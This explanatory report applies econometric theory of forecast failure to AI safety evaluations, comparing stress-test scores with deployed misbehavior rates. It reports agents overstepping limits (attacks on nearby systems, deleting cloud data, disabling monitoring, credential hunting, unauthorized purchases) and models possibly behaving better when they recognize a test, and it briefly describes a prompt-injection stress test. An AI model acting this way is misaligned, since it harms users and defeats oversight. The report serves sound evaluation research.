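# Why pre-deployment behavioral evaluations fail to predict post-deployment model behavior

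## Safety evaluations as forecasts

A behavioral evaluation tests what an AI model does in situations chosen by a tester. It may show whether the model gives out dangerous instructions, lies about its own work or deletes files without permission. Developers run many such tests before releasing a model, and the results help them decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protections. After release, they can measure how often the model does these things in real use, and this rate can differ greatly from what the tests suggested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most pre-deployment evaluations offer limited evidence about how often bad behavior will occur in use, and that developers may discover a new kind of failure only after the public has the model.

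Researchers can study the mismatch by treating a test result as a forecast and comparing it with how often the tested behavior occurs after deployment, as economists compare inflation forecasts with actual inflation.

### How developers test a model and what they publish

The tester gives a chatbot prompts, often whole conversations that stop just before the model's turn to reply. An agent, which is a model that can act through tools such as a browser or a command line, gets tasks in a working environment. A grader, often another language model with written instructions on what counts as a violation, labels each response. The score is the share of responses that pass, or the share that fail.

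For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected conversations from real traffic in which its earlier models had handled a request badly, gave them to the new model, and had a grader check each reply against the company's content policies. GPT-5.5 stayed within policy 82.2% of the time on the harassment prompts.

Anthropic ran a more elaborate evaluation, the automated audit in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, an "investigator" model played the user, invented or supplied the tools, and could rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery. The judge scored nearly every transcript on every dimension, relevant or not, so the average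 depends heavily on which scenarios are included. Anthropic considers the scores valuable "primarily for comparing models".

When developers release a model, they report such results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, factual errors, deception of users and disregard of restrictions, among other topics. It also includes findings from outside testers. Most of its figures compare the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

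The deployed rate is the frequency of a behavior in real use. To measure it, Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations after a release, scored them with the same graders they had used before it, and divided the number of offending replies by the total number of replies in the sample. Using the same graders matters because a stricter grader would raise the measured rate just as a worse model would. These rates are small, so they usually appear as counts per 100,000 replies. For example, 0.056% becomes 56 per 100,000.

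The deployed rate is also an imperfect measurement. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and they excluded business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with a file attached. The grader's mistakes also affect the rate. So does the choice between counting what the model writes and counting what reaches the user, since products add further filters around a model. Anthropic, by contrast, monitors its internal traffic, which mixes ordinary use with evaluation runs. It found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, or under 10 per 100,000.

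### What makes a statement a forecast

Unlike the claim "This model is safe", a forecast can be wrong by a definite amount, because it specifies a target quantity, a forecast origin (the moment it is made, using only the information available then), a horizon (the period it covers) and a measure of error.

Before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts of how the model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They predicted the share of replies that a fixed grader would assign to each of 20 kinds of misbehavior from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release. They filed these forecasts on March 6, 2026, then made their method more realistic and filed a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. A fair test of the method requires forecasts made without knowledge of the results, and the second set meets that requirement.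 However, only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model.

They mostly measure error by dividing the larger of forecast and outcome by the smaller, which this report calls the factor error. For a forecast *f* and a realized rate *r*, it is max(*f*/*r*, *r*/*f*), so a perfect forecast scores 1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000. A forecast of 15 per 100,000 is too high and a forecast of 6.67 is too low, but both have a factor error of 1.5.

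Dividing the outcome by the forecast is more informative than subtracting one from the other because misbehavior rates differ so much in size. Suppose a developer forecasts a rate of 1 per 100,000 for one behavior and observes 11, then forecasts 100 for another and observes 110. Both forecasts are off by 10 per 100,000, but the first outcome is 11 times the forecast and the second is 10% above it, so only the first would have changed anyone's view of the model.

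Factor error does not work when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half an event to every count and one reply to every sample, which turns zero in 100,000 into roughly 0.5 in 100,000. Forecasts three times too low and three times too high get the same score, although only the low one leads a developer to release a model that misbehaves more than expected. The score also ignores the absolute size of a miss. It is 2 both for a forecast of 50 bad replies per 100,000 when the outcome is 100 and for a forecast of 1 when the outcome is 2. The team accepts this because it cares more about large multiplicative misses than absolute differences. Factor error is not well suited to statistical testing, however, so for the formal hypothesis tests the team used a likelihood score, which measures how improbable the observed count was under the forecast.

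### Stress tests and rate forecasts

Developers want an evaluation to show how the model behaves in rare situations that are dangerous or difficult, and how often it will misbehave in everyday use. Williams and colleagues describe these two goals as intertwined in current practice. Stress tests serve the first goal, and their designers are right to fill them with hard cases, since a thousand ordinary conversations would mostly show a model behaving well. To forecast how often the model will misbehave, an evaluation needs ordinary and hard cases in the proportions in which users will bring them.

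A model's misbehavior rate in a stress test cannot stand in for its rate in deployment. The deployed rate is the sum, over all types of situation, of how common each type is multiplied by how often the model misbehaves in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50% of near-impossible tasks and in 0.01% of all other tasks. If one in 1,000 of the tasks it receives is near-impossible, the deployed rate is about 60 per 100,000. If one in 10,000 is near-impossible, the rate is about 15 per 100,000. A stress test made of near-impossible tasks would return 50% in both cases, because it measures how often the model misbehaves in those tasks but not how common they are in deployment.

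The GPT-5.5 card reports both kinds of test for harassment. On the hard prompts, the model broke policy 17.8% of the time. For the other test, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic with the previous model and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI estimated from these that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second.

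The GPT-6 Astra card shows an even larger contrast between two results for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One comes from a security exercise in which OpenAI chose extremely hard problems, some perhaps impossible, and recorded whether the model would attack nearby systems outside its assignment. At its highest reasoning setting and without the product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs.

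The other result comes from a deployment simulation, in which the tester replays past tasks with the model under study and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI took 54,218 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn. Another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then rated the severity of each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. The monitor flagged 73 turns (0.135%) at level 3 or above.

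The 55.4% rate is about 410 times the 0.135% rate, but that ratio doesn't isolate the effect of selecting hard cases. The exercise counted one kind of attack over a whole run, while the simulation counted any of eleven kinds of misbehavior in a single turn, and the working conditions also differed. Still, using 55.4% to estimate the model's everyday rate of misbehavior would have overstated it by a factor in the hundreds, and using 0.135% to estimate its rate on a near-impossible task would have understated it by about as much, which is more dangerous.

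The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made no attacks in the security exercise. In the simulation it drew 34 serious flags, or 0.063%, a little under half of its predecessor's rate, though it was flagged more often for hunting for credentials. Both tests showed an overall improvement, but the problem disappeared in the security exercise and only roughly halved in the simulation.

### Whether stress tests count as forecasts

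Developers could fairly object that they never offered their stress tests as forecasts, and their system cards support this. OpenAI writes that error rates on its hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". It also writes that the results of its tests for users under 18 "should not be interpreted as estimates of how frequently these behaviors occur" in typical use, and that its security exercise describes conduct under test conditions, "not normal production use". Anthropic lists as one blind spot of its audit that the scenarios are "not drawn from the distribution of real deployments".

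Anthropic is just as open about its harshest test of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for an agent in the material it reads. The attacking program had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. With the dedicated defenses off, it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considers these conditions far more favorable to the attacker than real ones and keeps the result as a "useful stress test", so it would be unfair to call the figure a failed forecast of how often attackers succeed against real customers.

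Even so, a developer has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision requires some belief about how the model will behave in use. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it was using hard-prompt tests for system cards and launch decisions. Whoever approves a model that fails 17.8% of hard harassment prompts must think that such prompts are rare, that the harm is tolerable, or that other safeguards will catch most of it. No one can check these beliefs about deployment later unless someone writes them down.

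Using the scores only to compare models still involves a forecast, though only of direction: if the old model was acceptable in use and the new one does better on the same hard cases, the new one will be acceptable too. This assumes that behavior on hard cases and behavior in ordinary use move together. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, they moved in the same direction but by different amounts. A model may also recognize a test and behave better in it, which would distort the comparison. Hard-prompt scores do not imply a deployed rate without some form of conversion. To get one, Williams and colleagues fit a separate line for each kind of misbehavior, relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the deployed rate across three earlier models. Three points are too few to give much support to a forecast from a line with two free parameters.

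The reply is strongest for behavior that is fairly common and moderately harmful, such as harassing messages or false reports of finished work, where the total damage is roughly the frequency times the damage per case. It is weaker for catastrophic acts. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" class for cyber capability because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and this is true however rarely ordinary users ask it to. Rate estimates also help little here, since OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Stress tests are better suited to these cases, but the people deciding on a release still need to estimate how many capable attackers will try and whether the safeguards will stop them, and that estimate will be more a judgment than a number.

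If a stress score is far from the deployed rate, any failed forecast lies in what someone inferred from the score about ordinary use, not in the score itself. Developers can make that inference explicit, as OpenAI did when it estimated a rate of 0.056% for harassment. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the finished product. It also warns that traffic drifts, that the method is experimental, and that some of its estimates are significantly biased. Even with these caveats, the estimate can be checked against traffic after release to see by what factor it was wrong, if it was.

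## Location shifts and forecast failure in econometrics

In the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a general theory of why economic forecasts that used to work suddenly stop working, and Jennifer Castle and others have since extended it. According to the theory, a forecasting model can leave out important causes and still be right on average. But if the average level of the quantity being forecast changes, even a perfect model of the past will keep making errors in the same direction.

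The theory is about forecast failure, which is narrower than inaccuracy. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) defines it as forecasts that are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data or its earlier record. Forecasts of a very volatile series may miss by a lot every time without failing in this sense, because their record leads people to expect large errors. The errors in the Bank of England's forecasts before the 2008 recession, however, were a surprise. *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models* (Hendry and Mizon, 2012) reports that in February 2007 the Bank forecast steady growth in UK output to the end of 2009. A year later it forecast a distinct slowdown, but one much milder than the collapse that followed.

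### The assumptions behind a forecast

According to *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016), traditional forecasting theory assumes that the model is a good representation of the process that produces the data, and that the structure of the economy will stay much the same over the forecast period. Under these assumptions, a forecaster should pick the model that fits past data best and expect it to do about as well in future.

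The argument for this strategy is mathematical. The conditional expectation of a quantity is its average value given everything known when the forecast is made. If the process doesn't change, this average is an unbiased forecast, so its errors average to zero over many forecasts, and no other unbiased forecast has a smaller mean squared error. Hendry and Mizon point out that the argument fails if the average shifts between the forecast and the outcome, because the forecast is then centered on the old average.

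Clements and Hendry replaced both assumptions with weaker ones. They assumed that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly. Economists call the real mechanism that produces the data the "data-generating process", and any difference between it and the forecaster's model a "mis-specification". Under the weaker assumptions, one can no longer prove that a well-specified model will forecast better than a badly specified one, or that the true causes of a quantity will predict it better than irrelevant variables.

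A wrong model and a changing economy have very different effects on forecasts, and a short derivation shows why.

### Why a missing variable leaves forecasts unbiased

Suppose that a quantity *y* depends on the previous period's values of two inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + ε

The slopes β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly each input affects *y*. The last term, ε, is random noise that averages zero and has variance σ². Suppose also that the process is stationary, so that averages, variances and relationships stay the same over time. If the inputs average κ₁ and κ₂, then *y* averages θ₀ = β₀ + β₁κ₁ + β₂κ₂, and the equation becomes:

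*y* = θ₀ + β₁(*z*₁ − κ₁) + β₂(*z*₂ − κ₂) + ε

Each bracket now contains an input's deviation from its own average, so each bracket averages zero.

A forecaster who doesn't know about *z*₂ fits an equation with *z*₁ alone. With plenty of data and no correlation between the inputs, the forecast is θ₀ + β₁(*z*₁ − κ₁), and its error is β₂(*z*₂ − κ₂) + ε. Both terms average zero, so the forecast is unbiased. But omitting *z*₂ makes it less precise, raising the error variance from σ² to σ² plus β₂² times the variance of *z*₂. If the inputs are correlated, the estimated slope on *z*₁ absorbs some of the influence of *z*₂, but the remaining error still averages zero.

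The loss of precision also doesn't count as forecast failure. The model omitted the same variable in the past, so the forecaster's past errors were already larger than necessary, and the new errors are the same size. Castle and colleagues conclude that a test comparing the model's past fit with its forecasts will not detect a problem. Leaving out a variable with a very small slope can even improve forecasts, because the forecaster avoids the error of estimating that slope.

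### What happens when the mean moves

Now suppose that the forecaster has found the exact equation, with both inputs and the right slopes. At the forecast origin the average of *y* moves from θ₀ to θ₀∗, and everything else stays the same. The forecast still contains θ₀ and the outcome contains θ₀∗, so the error is:

(θ₀∗ − θ₀) + ε

The forecast error averages θ₀∗ − θ₀, which is the size of the location shift, a lasting change in the average level of the quantity. Later errors have the same average because nothing in the formula shrinks with time, so the bias lasts until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ₀.

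Re-estimating the mean from all the available data adapts slowly to a shift. With 100 observations from before the shift and 10 from after it, the average of all 110 has moved only one eleventh of the way to the new mean. Some methods adapt much faster but are less precise. In real economies, a shift may also take time to have its full effect, so Castle and colleagues expect the data to show a smooth movement more often than a sudden step.

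A location shift persists, unlike a single freak event. A freak event can cause an equally large error, but the next outcome comes from the old distribution and may fall on either side of the forecast. After a shift, the errors keep the same sign. The Bank of England made a run of such errors when UK inflation rose rapidly from 2021. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, attribute the failure partly to unpredictable shocks and partly to slow reactions. They argue that the growing errors of the same sign gave the Bank enough information to revise its forecasts sooner.

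### Changes in slopes and in inputs

A change in the slopes has a much milder effect if the averages stay where they were. Suppose that β₁ becomes β₁∗ while θ₀ and κ₁ are unchanged. The error is:

(β₁∗ − β₁)(*z*₁ − κ₁) + ε

The bracket with *z*₁ still averages zero, so there is no bias. The variance rises by (β₁∗ − β₁)² times the variance of *z*₁. Clements and Hendry illustrated the difference with a simulated economy of two variables, each dependent on past values of both. They changed every intercept and slope by between 30 and 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, while keeping the long-run means the same. A plot of the resulting data looks almost identical to one with no change. When they moved only the means, by three standard deviations, the break was obvious.

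The condition about the averages is hard to meet, however, because θ₀ depends on the slopes. If β₁ changes while the intercept β₀ stays the same, the average of *y* moves by (β₁∗ − β₁)κ₁, which is zero only if the input averages zero. So in practice, a change in how strongly an input affects *y* will often cause a location shift. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) derive this case in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*.

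The average of an input can change too. Suppose the equation for *y* stays constant, but the average of *z*₂ changes from κ₂ to κ₂∗. The average of *y* then changes by β₂(κ₂∗ − κ₂). A forecaster who includes *z*₂ and can observe its current value has no added bias, because the forecast moves with the outcome. A forecaster who left *z*₂ out now has a bias of β₂(κ₂∗ − κ₂), although the omission caused no bias before. The bias is the same for a forecaster who includes *z*₂ but has to predict it and assumes it will stay at its old average.

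*An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) shows that predicting an input reduces forecast bias only if the prediction is closer to the input's new mean than the old mean was. Adding an input because it explains past shifts therefore helps only if the forecaster can predict its next shift or observe it in time.

Less obviously, forecasts can also become biased when the average of *y* stays the same. Suppose the input's average moves and the intercept changes by an offsetting amount. If the forecaster keeps subtracting the old average κ₂ from the input, the forecasts will move away from the outcome's unchanged average. Castle, Clements and Hendry find no bias when slopes and input means all change together around a constant θ₀, but this holds only if the forecaster measures the inputs from their new means. In all these cases, bias comes from a gap between the average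 outcome and the average forecast, and a change in either can create that gap.

### Models that return to the old mean

The examples so far had no memory, but most economic series depend on their own past. A simple equation for such a series is:

*x*ₜ = μ + ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + γ*z*ₜ + ε

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the last value carries over, and γ measures the effect of an input *z*. If *z* averages zero, *x* has a long-run mean of θ = μ/(1 − ρ). Rearranging the equation gives the change in *x* from one period to the next:

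*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ = −(1 − ρ)(*x*ₜ₋₁ − θ) + γ*z*ₜ + ε

The first term is negative when *x* is above its long-run mean θ and positive when *x* is below it, so *x* tends to move back toward θ. Each period closes a fraction 1 − ρ of the gap. With ρ = 0.8 and θ = 50, a current value of 40 leads to a forecast of 42.

A model that works this way, called an equilibrium-correction model, forecasts well as long as its long-run mean is right, because temporary deviations tend to fade. After a location shift, the series settles around a new mean θ∗, but the model treats every value near θ∗ as a temporary deviation from the old mean θ. Each new forecast therefore moves part of the way back to θ. Once *x* has reached its new mean, the average error is (1 − ρ)(θ∗ − θ) in every period. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, notes that the forecasts tend to move in the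 opposite direction to the data.

The class of equilibrium-correction models is very large. Hendry and Mizon include in it all regressions, systems of equations in which several variables depend on one another's past values, the theoretical models that central banks use, and the standard models of volatility in financial markets. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) calls the use of equilibrium-correction models "ubiquitous" and adds that they often produce large and systematic errors.

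Equilibrium-correction models used to be called error-correction models. Clements and Hendry explain the change of name with a case from British monetary history. In 1984 UK banks began to pay interest on retail current accounts, which made it cheaper to hold money there and raised the long-run demand for M1, a measure of cash and such accounts. Clements and Hendry estimated a model of M1, income, inflation and interest rates on data from 1964 to mid-1985 and forecast the next four years. The model fitted the past well, and its equation for M1 had been stable for almost a decade. Yet its one-quarter-ahead forecasts repeatedly showed inflation-adjusted M1 falling during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside the model's 95% intervals. The model was correcting toward its old equilibrium, which made the errors worse.

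The missing variable was the interest rate on the accounts themselves. Before 1984 that rate had been zero, so leaving it out had caused no error, and tests on earlier data could not have revealed its effect. A variable can be irrelevant in every test a forecaster runs and still become the main cause of error when it starts to change.

Re-estimating an equilibrium-correction model after a shift can also distort the estimates. Castle, Doornik and Hendry show that fitting one constant mean to data from before and after a shift tends to move the estimate of ρ toward 1. A model with ρ close to 1 hardly returns to any mean, which can improve its forecasts but misdescribes the economy. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry warn in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (2008) that updating can make the long-run relationship between the variables disappear from the estimates.

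### A worked example

Hendry and Mizon (2012) illustrated the comparison by simulating the equation for *x* above with μ = 10, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 1. The input *z* has mean zero, and both *z* and the noise have variance 1. The long-run mean of *x* is 10/0.2 = 50.

In an economy that doesn't change, a forecaster who doesn't know about *z* predicts 10 + 0.8 times the last value. The forecast errors average zero and have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, compared with 1 for the complete model. Not knowing about *z* therefore makes the errors about 40% larger, and the forecaster can see these larger errors in the past record.

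A second forecaster has the complete model and knows the future values of *z*, but ρ drops from 0.8 to 0.4 after the forecast origin, and the forecaster goes on using 0.8. The long-run mean of *x* falls from 50 to 10/0.6, or about 16.7. In the simulation the change lasts five periods before ρ returns to 0.8. If *x* starts at 50, the average outcome in the first period is 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30, and the average forecast is 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. In the second period, the average outcome is 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22, and the average forecast is 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34.

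| Period | Average outcome after the shift | Average forecast, complete model | Average error, complete model | Average error, incomplete model without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | −12.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | −7.0 | 0 |
| 6 (ρ back to 0.8) | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0 | 0 |

The complete model's average error is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise in the first period and still seven times in the fifth. The error shrinks because the model starts each forecast from the latest observed value, but it would never have fallen below about 6.7 times the standard deviation if the change had lasted. From the second period through the fifth, the model forecasts a rise while *x* keeps falling. For instance, when the observed value is 22, it forecasts a rise to 27.6, but *x* falls to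 18.8. In the sixth period the old equation is valid again, and the bias disappears at once without any change to the model.

Hendry and Mizon varied the simulation to show that the shift in the long-run mean, rather than the change in ρ itself, causes the forecast failure. They set the intercept to zero, which keeps the long-run mean at zero whatever the value of ρ. Halving ρ then had only a slight effect on the forecasts, both with the complete model and with the one that omits *z*. By the formula for slope changes, the standard deviation of the complete model's first forecast error rises from 1 to about 1.4, and the error's average stays at zero.

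Another version kept the intercept at zero but let *z* average 10, which again puts the long-run mean at 50. Halving ρ produced almost the same failure as before, even though the model was correct for the past and had no intercept that could shift, and the forecaster knew every future value of *z*.

In the last version, the forecaster omits *z*, which averages 10, and the intercept jumps from 10 to 50 while ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Nearly everything about the model is now wrong, but the long-run mean is (10 + 10)/0.2 = 100 before the change and (50 + 10)/0.6 = 100 after it, and the forecasts show no failure.

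### Output and unemployment in the 2008 recession

A simulation can only show that the theory is consistent, but Castle, Clements and Hendry compared two series from the same real recession. For UK output, they estimated models on data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead, from the start of 2008 to the first half of 2011. They chose four of the models, all standard ones, for their good fit to past data. On average, three of these forecast growth between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points too high. The fourth, which allowed for past shifts in the growth rate, was about 0.3 points too high on average, but it also made large errors in individual quarters.

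For unemployment, they used annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast the years 2009 to 2014. None of the four standard models had an average error above 0.2 percentage points. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8% when output fell by 6% in 2008–09. The rise might have been much larger, since unemployment had gone from 7% to 10% when output fell by 2% in the early 1990s.

The models forecast this well because they related unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth. Growth collapsed, but the Bank of England cut interest rates to 0.5% and bought bonds to bring down long-term rates, so the gap did not widen as it otherwise would have. The relationship, with a long-run unemployment rate of about 5%, had been fairly constant for 150 years and remained so. A model based on output growth alone forecast a large rise in unemployment that did not occur.

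This is good evidence that a turbulent period need not cause forecast failure if the mean of the relevant relationship does not shift. It is a weaker test of whether the theory can predict forecast failure, because nobody could have used it in 2007 to work out that output would shift and unemployment would not. The team also found that the same kind of unemployment model did worse than simpler methods in two other periods, the late 1940s and the late 1970s.

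### Where the result needs qualifying

Even under these derivations, a model that matched the data-generating process at all times, including during the shift, would never fail. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, write that a structural break is as much a feature of the model as of the process. If an equation includes a term for the event that moves the mean, its parameters stay constant and there is no break. But forecasters seldom know of the event in advance. Forecast failure therefore requires both a shift and a model that leaves it out, and omitting a variable is harmless only while its mean stays constant.

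Forecasts can also fail in ways other than bias. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic* (2018) treats a rise in the variance of the target as another cause of forecast instability, even when the relationship between the target and its predictors is unchanged. Such changes, and the extra variance from altered slopes, matter to a forecaster who needs a reliable range as well as a reliable average. Clements and Hendry add that a change in slopes can badly mislead policymakers even when it hardly affects the forecasts, because policymakers use the slopes to predict the effect of a decision.

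A shift can also make forecasts fail even if it ends before the forecast origin. Castle, Doornik and Hendry found that a very simple model of monthly UK output, estimated on 2019 and 2020, described the pandemic lockdowns poorly but gave good forecasts for 2021 and the first half of 2022. Adding seven terms to capture the sudden falls and recoveries made the fit to the past excellent but the forecasts very bad. They suspected that the lockdowns had changed how output depends on its own past, and showed that such a change can cause later forecasts to fail by leaving the latest observation far from the new long-run mean. The suspicion turned out to be wrong for this series. They got better forecasts by replacing the seven terms with separate ones for March and April 2020, or for March, April and May, which they chose using a separate analysis of the pandemic's effect on output. They concluded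 that modeling often requires judgment.

A failed forecast does not reveal what changed. Hendry and Mizon produced nearly the same fall in a simulated series by changing different combinations of the intercept, ρ and γ, and argue that no one could tell the combinations apart until long afterwards. In their 2011 paper, they list 19 components of a forecast error. A large miss is therefore a reason to suspect a shift in the mean, but there are other explanations, three of them common enough to check first.

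One explanation for an apparent forecast failure is that the errors are of ordinary size but the interval used to judge them is too narrow. Forecasters usually use an interval of about two standard errors on each side of the forecast. If past errors tend to come in runs, the standard formula can underestimate the interval's width. Castle and colleagues advise adding more past values to the equation until the runs disappear. The model may still omit important variables, but its intervals will have about the right width.

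A missing intercept can also make forecasts fail without a location shift. The proof that omitted variables cause no bias assumes that the equation gets the average right. If *y* averages 50, the inputs average zero and the equation has no intercept, the forecasts will average zero and the errors will average 50. An omitted trend is worse, because the gap between the outcomes and the forecasts grows every period. Both mistakes show up in past data, so a forecaster who tests the equation carefully should find them before making a forecast.

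The remaining explanation is a data error at the forecast origin. In the worked example, a first estimate of *x* that is 5 too high makes the next forecast 0.8 × 5 = 4 too high, as if the mean had moved. The apparent shift disappears when the statistical office corrects the figure, but it can recur if forecasters estimate their models on fully revised data and have to start each forecast from a first release. Clements and Hendry show that when first releases are too low or too high on average, this mismatch biases the forecasts even if neither the economy nor the model changes.

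With only one unusual observation, a forecaster can't tell a measurement error from the start of a real shift. Castle and colleagues stress that the forecaster should follow the new figure if the mean has moved but discount it if it is a measurement error. The wrong response makes the next forecast worse, and finding out which response was right may take several more periods of data.

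## What can shift between testing and release

The theory of forecast failure concerns a quantity whose average level can move. For model releases, a suitable quantity is the test-deployment gap, the logarithm of the ratio between a behavior's deployed rate and its rate in the evaluation. If *x* is the test rate, *r* the deployed rate and *g* the gap, then:

log *r* = log *x* + *g*

The equation is true by definition. A developer can use it to forecast by estimating the gap *g* from earlier releases and adding that estimate to the logarithm of a new model's test rate. The forecast's error, in logarithms, is the true gap minus the estimated gap, so even a large gap causes no error if it stays the same from one release to the next.

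### A constant gap and a changing gap

Suppose a developer has released models A and B and is about to release C. On the same stress test, A failed 10% of the time and B failed 20%. After release, A misbehaved in 20 of every 100,000 replies and B in 40, so each model's test rate was 500 times its deployed rate. C fails the test 5% of the time, so the developer divides by 500 and forecasts misbehavior in 10 of every 100,000 replies.

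| | A | B | C, same gap | C, changed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rate | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Forecast per 100,000 | | | 10 | 10 |
| Deployed rate per 100,000 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Gap (natural logarithm) | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −4.6 |
| Factor error | | | 1 | 5 |

If a test overstates misbehavior by a factor of 500 and the gap holds, dividing the test rate by 500 gives a perfect forecast. If the ratio drops to 100, the same calculation gives a forecast that is too low by a factor of five. If the new ratio lasts, the gap has had a location shift, and later forecasts will also be too low. Averaging the gaps of A, B and C would still make the next model's forecast too low by a factor of about 2.9.

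The rates that Williams and colleagues published for four ChatGPT models include examples of both patterns. The test was OpenAI's set of hard prompts.

| Model | Hate: test rate | Hate: deployed per 100,000 | Hate: ratio | Harassment: test rate | Harassment: deployed per 100,000 | Harassment: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,030 | 24.1% | 32.0 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 420 | 29.4% | 70.4 | 420 |
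| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 120 | 19.0% | 56.0 | 340 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |

For harassment, the ratio hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Dividing GPT-5.4's test rate by GPT-5.2's ratio would have given a forecast of 62 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 63. For hate, applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of about 2 per 100,000, roughly a ninth of the actual rate.

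### What can change the gap

Users may start to send different requests. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi et al., 2026) tested six models on matched medical questions in English and Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from 2 (correct) down to −1 (actively harmful). Five small models of the kind that run on local hardware averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a frontier model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. The study is small, with 128 responses, but its averages can illustrate how a change in the mix of languages affects performance. If Hausa questions grow from 1% to 20% of a small model's traffic, its average in use falls from about 1.55 to 1.25, while its score on an English test stays at 1.57. The frontier model's average would fall only from 2.00 to 1.95, so a correction calculated for one model would be wrong for the other.

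*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured how a change in the kind of prompts affects forecasts of a small model's failures. The team fitted the forecasts on 44 mild prompts and checked them on about 890 prompts of other kinds. The forecast error was higher in nine of ten runs than when both sets came from the same mix.

Behavior in use can also drift while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates week by week and found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They could not attribute all of this variation to users, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model) in the same period.

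The system prompt is part of a model's environment. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy in their instructions on when to ask the user before acting. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, it cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Users get the version with the policy. A developer who tested Astra without the policy and assumed the same proportional reduction as Sol's would have predicted a rate of 1.4%, about half the measured rate.

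The software that organizes a model's work, called a scaffold, can raise one model's score on a safety test and lower another's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. Map-reduce, one of the scaffolds, splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Map-reduce seems to have had such a large effect because it changed the questions themselves, usually by removing the multiple-choice options when it split them. The other two scaffolds had almost no effect on average, so a new scaffold does not always change the results.

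A simulated tool can stop matching the real one. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, in which simulated tools returned invented account data in the real format. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and the team had to continually maintain the formats, examples and login arrangements. If a team stops maintaining its simulator, the gap between behavior in testing and after release can change even if the model stays the same.

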